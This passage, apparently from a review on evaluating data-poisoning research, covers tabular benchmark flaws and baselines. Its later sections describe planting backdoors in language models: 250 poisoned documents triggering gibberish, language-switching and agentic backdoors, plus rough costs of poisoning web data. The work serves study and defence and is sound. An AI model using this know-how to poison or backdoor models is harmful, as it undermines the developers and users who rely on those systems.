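MNIST as a whole is less robust than its reputation suggests. With all ten digits and 3% poison, earlier attacks raised the error of logistic regression from 7.7% to 30.6%, and the error of a support vector machine from 7.4% to 15.4% even though a filter removed outliers. When all ten digits are included, an attacker can concentrate on the pair that is easiest to confuse. For CIFAR-10, the theory predicts that a linear model on raw pixels, which Suya and colleagues didn't test, would be highly vulnerable, and that one using a good network's features would be less so.

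### The case for an undefended baseline

Low error under attack doesn't show that a defence works if the dataset resists the attack without one. Suya and colleagues tested a filter that removes outliers, similar to the one Steinhardt and colleagues studied, and their results show how misleading it can be to report only the error with the defence in place.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Clean error, no defence (%) | Clean error, filter (%) | Error under attack, no defence (%) | Error under attack, filter (%) |
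|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Enron, 3% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 34.8 | 28.8 |

Compared with no defence, the filter prevented about six points of error on both the digits and Enron, although the last column alone makes it look excellent on the digits and nearly useless on Enron. Enron was also vulnerable in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, where 3% poison raised the error from 3% to 23% despite several filters.

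At the usual 3% poisoning rate, the MNIST ones and sevens are a weak test of this filter. The error is 3.6% under attack without the filter and 2.4% on clean data with it, so even perfect protection could lower the error by only 1.2 points. A researcher who ran the undefended baseline first would see this and either raise the poisoning rate or choose another dataset.

The theory suggests what such a baseline would show on each of the five datasets, for a linear model and 3% poison within the natural range of the data:

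| Dataset | Likely undefended result | Consequence for testing a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, *setosa* and *versicolor* | No added errors (inference) | The defence has nothing to prevent |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | A few more wrong diagnoses (inference) | Chance could hide the benefit, so the test needs many splits |
| Spambase | Large increase without clipping (inference) | The test should compare the defence with clipping alone |
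| MNIST | 2 to 7 points on the tested pairs, up to 23 on all ten digits | The choice of digits can decide the result |
| CIFAR-10 | Large on raw pixels (inference), smaller with good features | The test should use the same features with and without the defence |

An undefended baseline model needs its own attack, because false examples designed to get past a filter stay closer to the real data than they otherwise would have to. Reusing them on that model would understate the damage an attacker could do and make the defence look less useful than it is.

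When attackers in federated learning can rewrite updates, a simple limit such as norm bounding is a fairer baseline for a defence than the plain mean. A single client can ruin the plain mean on any dataset, so almost any defence looks good next to it. Comparison with norm bounding would show whether a more complicated rule adds anything.

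## What results on small benchmarks show about deployed systems

Comparison with an undefended model can show that a defence helps on Spambase or MNIST, but critics have four main reasons to doubt that it would also protect a mail server or a hospital. Benchmark data are clean and never change. The researcher invents the attacker. Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, although a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. This invented attacker also usually edits numbers in a table, whereas a real one would have to alter an email, a program or a tissue sample.

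### Data that never change

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers for ten common mistakes. The papers applied machine learning to security problems such as malware and came from four leading conferences over ten years. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third could settle disagreements.

Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least to some extent, meaning that their data did not represent the problem well. Data snooping, which is training with information that nobody would have in practice, affected 73%. For instance, a malware detector might learn from programs newer than the ones in its test. Unsuitable threat models, laboratory-only tests and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three of the ten problems, and the text discussed only 22% of the instances.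 The papers were not a random sample, but all 49 authors who answered a survey agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the problems.

Arp and colleagues also measured how much sampling bias can matter. In a large public collection of Android apps, most harmless apps come from Google Play, while most apps that many virus scanners flag come from Chinese app stores. The researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, then added 1,000 malicious apps to each, from Chinese stores in one and from Google Play in the other. They trained a linear classifier on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

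| Features | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores (%) | Malware from Google Play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| | Malware detected | 96.4 | 84.6 |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| | Malware detected | 88.3 | 73.4 |

With the DREBIN features, the number of missed apps per 1,000 malicious ones rose from 36 to 154, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points because ten of every eleven apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com. The classifier had partly learned to recognize the Google Play store, much as a filter trained on Spambase can learn to recognize George's mail.

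Comparisons between methods may carry over to new data better than their scores do. Every model was less accurate on new test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the ranking barely changed. But Recht and colleagues collected the new CIFAR-10 photographs in the same way as the originals, and nobody was trying to fool the models. Spammers change their messages to get past filters, so a ranking on Spambase's emails from 1999 is weaker evidence about today's spam than a ranking on CIFAR-10 is about other photographs.

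### Invented attackers

The attacker that researchers invent for a test can be stronger or weaker than real attackers. A test against an attacker with full knowledge does not measure how likely an attack is. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organizations knew about adversarial examples, but some considered such attacks "futuristic".

Researchers have since estimated what poisoning would take in practice. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that a planted web comment reaches a language model's training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would therefore have to post on about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. For images, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400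 million images, would cost about $60.

These estimates make it plausible that an attacker can insert some data into a training set collected from the open web. They don't justify assuming the 3% poisoning rate common in experiments on small datasets. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is 40,000 images, while 3% would be 12 million.

A simulated attack can also be too conspicuous. Kitsune is an intrusion detector that calculates 115 features for each network packet and passes them through 13 small neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the number is unusually high or low. The test data included a simulated infection with Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The rule probably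 wouldn't detect a real infection, which would make up a tiny share of the traffic. As with Holte's one-feature classifier, its success mainly shows that the test was too easy.

### Errors with different costs

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, 99% of its alarms are correct. Arp and colleagues point out that if there are 100 harmless events for every attack, about half of its alarms are wrong. For example, 10,000 harmless events would produce 100 false alarms, and 100 attacks would produce 99 correct ones.

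Suppose an attacker poisons 3% of the training data and raises the share of harmless events that the detector flags from 1% to 3%. On the balanced benchmark, accuracy falls from 99% to 98%. This one-point drop is smaller than the poisoning rate, so the attack isn't effective by Suya and colleagues' standard. In the realistic setting, false alarms triple to 300 and only a quarter of all alarms are correct, so the staff might well stop reading them.

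This is the easiest of the four objections to meet. Researchers can report the two kinds of error separately, as Hopkins and colleagues did for Spambase in 1999, and anyone can then recalculate the results for a different mix of classes. But small test sets limit how precisely these error rates can be measured. A 20% test split of the Diagnostic breast cancer data has about 71 benign cases, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 1.4%. A team can't use these data to tell whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.5%.

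### Numbers without an object

Many of the rows an attacker can insert into Spambase describe emails that can't exist. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) deals with the same problem in chemistry, where a program can check whether a molecule obeys chemical rules before a model trains on it. The paper distinguishes the poisoning rate an attacker attempts from the share of those attempts that pass the check. If an attacker tries to poison 3% of the data and the check rejects two-thirds of the poisoned molecules, about 1% of the training data is poisoned.

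Such a check mainly stops careless attackers. The paper's own attack creates only valid molecules, so they all pass. A benchmark without checks can therefore exaggerate the danger from existing attacks, but adding a check and rerunning the same attacks can make a system look safer than it is. As with other defences, the check needs to be tested against an attack designed to pass it.

This objection is weaker for image datasets. Someone who poisons a collection of web images can upload an altered file directly, so changing pixels in CIFAR-10 is close to what a real attacker would do. The objection matters again when a camera takes the picture, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment with stop signs.

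### The same 250 documents in small and large language models

Experiments on small datasets usually report the poisoning rate as a percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples determines success against language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

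The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

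The researchers measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A researcher who had tested only the smallest model and assumed that the same percentage applied to the largest would have expected it to need about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the actual number.

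Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments. In the first, they continued training an existing model to plant a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the second, they fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

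### Why a poisoning rate may not transfer

3% of Spambase is 138 emails. If an attack's success depends on the number of false emails rather than their share of the data, the same 138 would be enough against a filter trained on 4.6 million emails, where they make up only 0.003%. A developer who relied on the percentage would overestimate the number of emails the attacker needs by a factor of a thousand.

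The number of poisoned examples probably matters for backdoors because the trigger almost never occurs in clean data, so additional clean text does little to teach the model that the trigger is meaningless. Untargeted poisoning has to change predictions for ordinary inputs, and every clean example counteracts that change. In Biggio and colleagues' experiment, only 100 clean digits counteracted the single false one.

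Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied untargeted damage in language models by corrupting part of the training text and measuring how much the perplexity on clean text rose. The relative increase was approximately Cεᵃ, where ε is the share of corrupted text and C and a are fitted constants. They prove that a should normally be 2 if the loss depends smoothly on ε, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponent they measured was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. The share therefore does matter for untargeted poisoning, but researchers still can't apply a result from a small model directly to a large one.

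### Objections and later tests

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, and that leading models are much larger than any tested. Souly and colleagues note that they did not check whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their language-switching backdoor gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text.

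In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case of a backdoor in an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked in the finished agent, although the researchers ran each of these tests only once. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, it often worked, and more often in larger models. All the models in that comparison were trained on the same amount of text, so neither the share nor the number of poisoned documents explains the difference. A test on a small model can therefore understate the danger to a large one.

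Other experiments also suggest that the threshold depends on the behaviour. In 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, but no attack worked with fewer than 750. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of an attack that changes a model's preferences depended on the share instead.

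The count of 250 shows that a larger training set doesn't always dilute poison, but developers can't use it as a safety limit because, like a rate of 3%, it isn't universal.

### Uses of small benchmarks

That refutation shows how a limited experiment can settle a general question. If someone claims that a defence stops all attacks of a certain kind, one successful attack on MNIST disproves the claim. Carlini and Wagner didn't need a larger dataset to show that a detector of adversarial digits failed. A defence's success on MNIST is much weaker evidence for such a claim, as they warned. The counterexample must also fall within the claim, so an attack on a classifier trained on 100 digits doesn't refute a claim about classifiers trained on thousands.

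Experiments on small datasets are also quicker to repeat. Fang and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs, while Souly and colleagues could manage three per setting, and Hu and colleagues only one for their lowest poisoning rates. A single run can mislead, because Hu and colleagues' main results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random choices. Researchers can find a new defence's obvious flaws on Spambase in an afternoon and run larger experiments only on the defences that pass.

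However, this kind of screening can reject good ideas. If a voting defence split 120 Iris flowers among 50 models, most would train on only two or three flowers, and many would get no examples of at least one of the three species. The defence would look useless, although the same method works well on MNIST. Researchers should drop an idea after a failed small test only if the cause of the failure would also be present at full scale.

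The third advantage of small benchmarks is that researchers can get exact answers. With data on 80 Iris flowers, a solver can find the most damaging attack possible. When an attack on a language model fails, nobody can tell whether a better one was available.

### Problems that are harder to define

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on a digit classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong digit. If the goal is to make a language model produce harmful text, someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful.

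All the difficulties they list apply to poisoning. Developers train a language model in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one. Attackers also have no good way to calculate the most effective false example for a language model, although they can for a simple digit classifier. A rigorous experiment also needs a comparison model trained without poison, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

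Rando and colleagues point out that ten years of work haven't solved even the much simpler problem of small changes to images. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a real system is useful when the potential harm is clear. But they think researchers who want to understand attacks and defences should study narrow, precisely defined problems, where they can tell whether a new method is better than an old one.

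They also discuss an opposing view, that the problems only seem harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. This view has some merit, because a precise definition can lead researchers to work for years on the wrong problem. For example, digit classifiers that resisted small changes to every pixel failed against large changes to a few.

The experiment by Souly and colleagues is a compromise between the two views, and Rando and Carlini worked on both papers. The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, which can be measured automatically by perplexity during training, without a judge. This let the researchers test a precise question on fairly large models, but few real attackers would want such a backdoor.

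### TabularBench: tables with rules

The most direct replacement for the older tabular datasets is *TabularBench*, a benchmark for evasion attacks. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) looked for public datasets from real applications whose features obey known rules, and found only five that met their criteria. In the phishing data, for example, the host name can't be longer than the whole web address. The attack they use searches for a small change that fools the model without breaking these rules, and it counts as a failure if the changed example breaks one.

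The researchers tested more than 200 models. The table shows the results for one type of neural network, TabTransformer, with ordinary training and with adversarial training. Accuracy under attack covers only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses.

| Dataset | Examples | Rules | Accuracy without attack, ordinary training (%) | Under attack, ordinary training (%) | Under attack, adversarial training (%) |
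|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked computers (network traffic) | 198,128 | 360 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Loan applications | 1,220,092 | 9 | 69.5 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
| Malware | 17,584 | 7 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 14 | 93.6 | 8.9 | 56.7 |
| Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 31 | 75.5 | 45.9 | 65.1 |

The loan and phishing data are good tests of a defence, since the undefended model fails almost completely under attack. The malware data are a poor test because none of the five types of network lost more than two points of accuracy on them, even without a defence. Simonetto and colleagues therefore left them out of their further experiments. Models trained on a realistic dataset can evidently resist attack as well as those trained on the MNIST ones and sevens. The table also shows little loss on the traffic data, but another type of network fell from 96% to 0%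 on them.

Simonetto and colleagues also found that attacks that ignore the rules make models look more robust than they are, probably because many of the changed examples break a rule and count as failed attacks. Such attacks can also make the wrong model or defence look best.

TabularBench largely answers the objection that there is no real object, though its attacks still change features rather than actual programs or web pages. It also includes a realistically rare class, since only 0.7% of the traffic examples are malicious. It does less to address the other objections. The datasets are fixed, and the attacker is still invented. For instance, it is hard to see who would make small changes to an intensive care patient's measurements to alter a survival forecast. The attacker is limited by Euclidean distance, which doesn't reflect how difficult or expensive a change would be. Because the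 benchmark covers only evasion, it can't replace Spambase or Breast Cancer Wisconsin in poisoning research.

### Poisoning benchmarks for language models

*PoisonForge* (2026) tests targeted poisoning of language models trained to follow instructions. The attacker tries to make a model favour certain names, years or places when it performs a particular task. For names, poisoning with fixed names succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% for poisoning meant to teach the model a whole category of names. For years and places, category poisoning could do better. The average success rates on two of the tasks were only 22.0% and 12.3%. A single figure for a model's vulnerability would hide these differences.

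Benchmarks like this address part of the criticism, because the poisoned examples are texts that someone could submit and the models are much closer to those in use than a linear classifier on 57 features. But the attacker's access to the training data is still an assumption, and a success rate doesn't measure how much harm each success would do.

Scale is also a problem for older results of this kind. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including the PoisonBench benchmark, did not examine how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only the percentage of poisoned examples.
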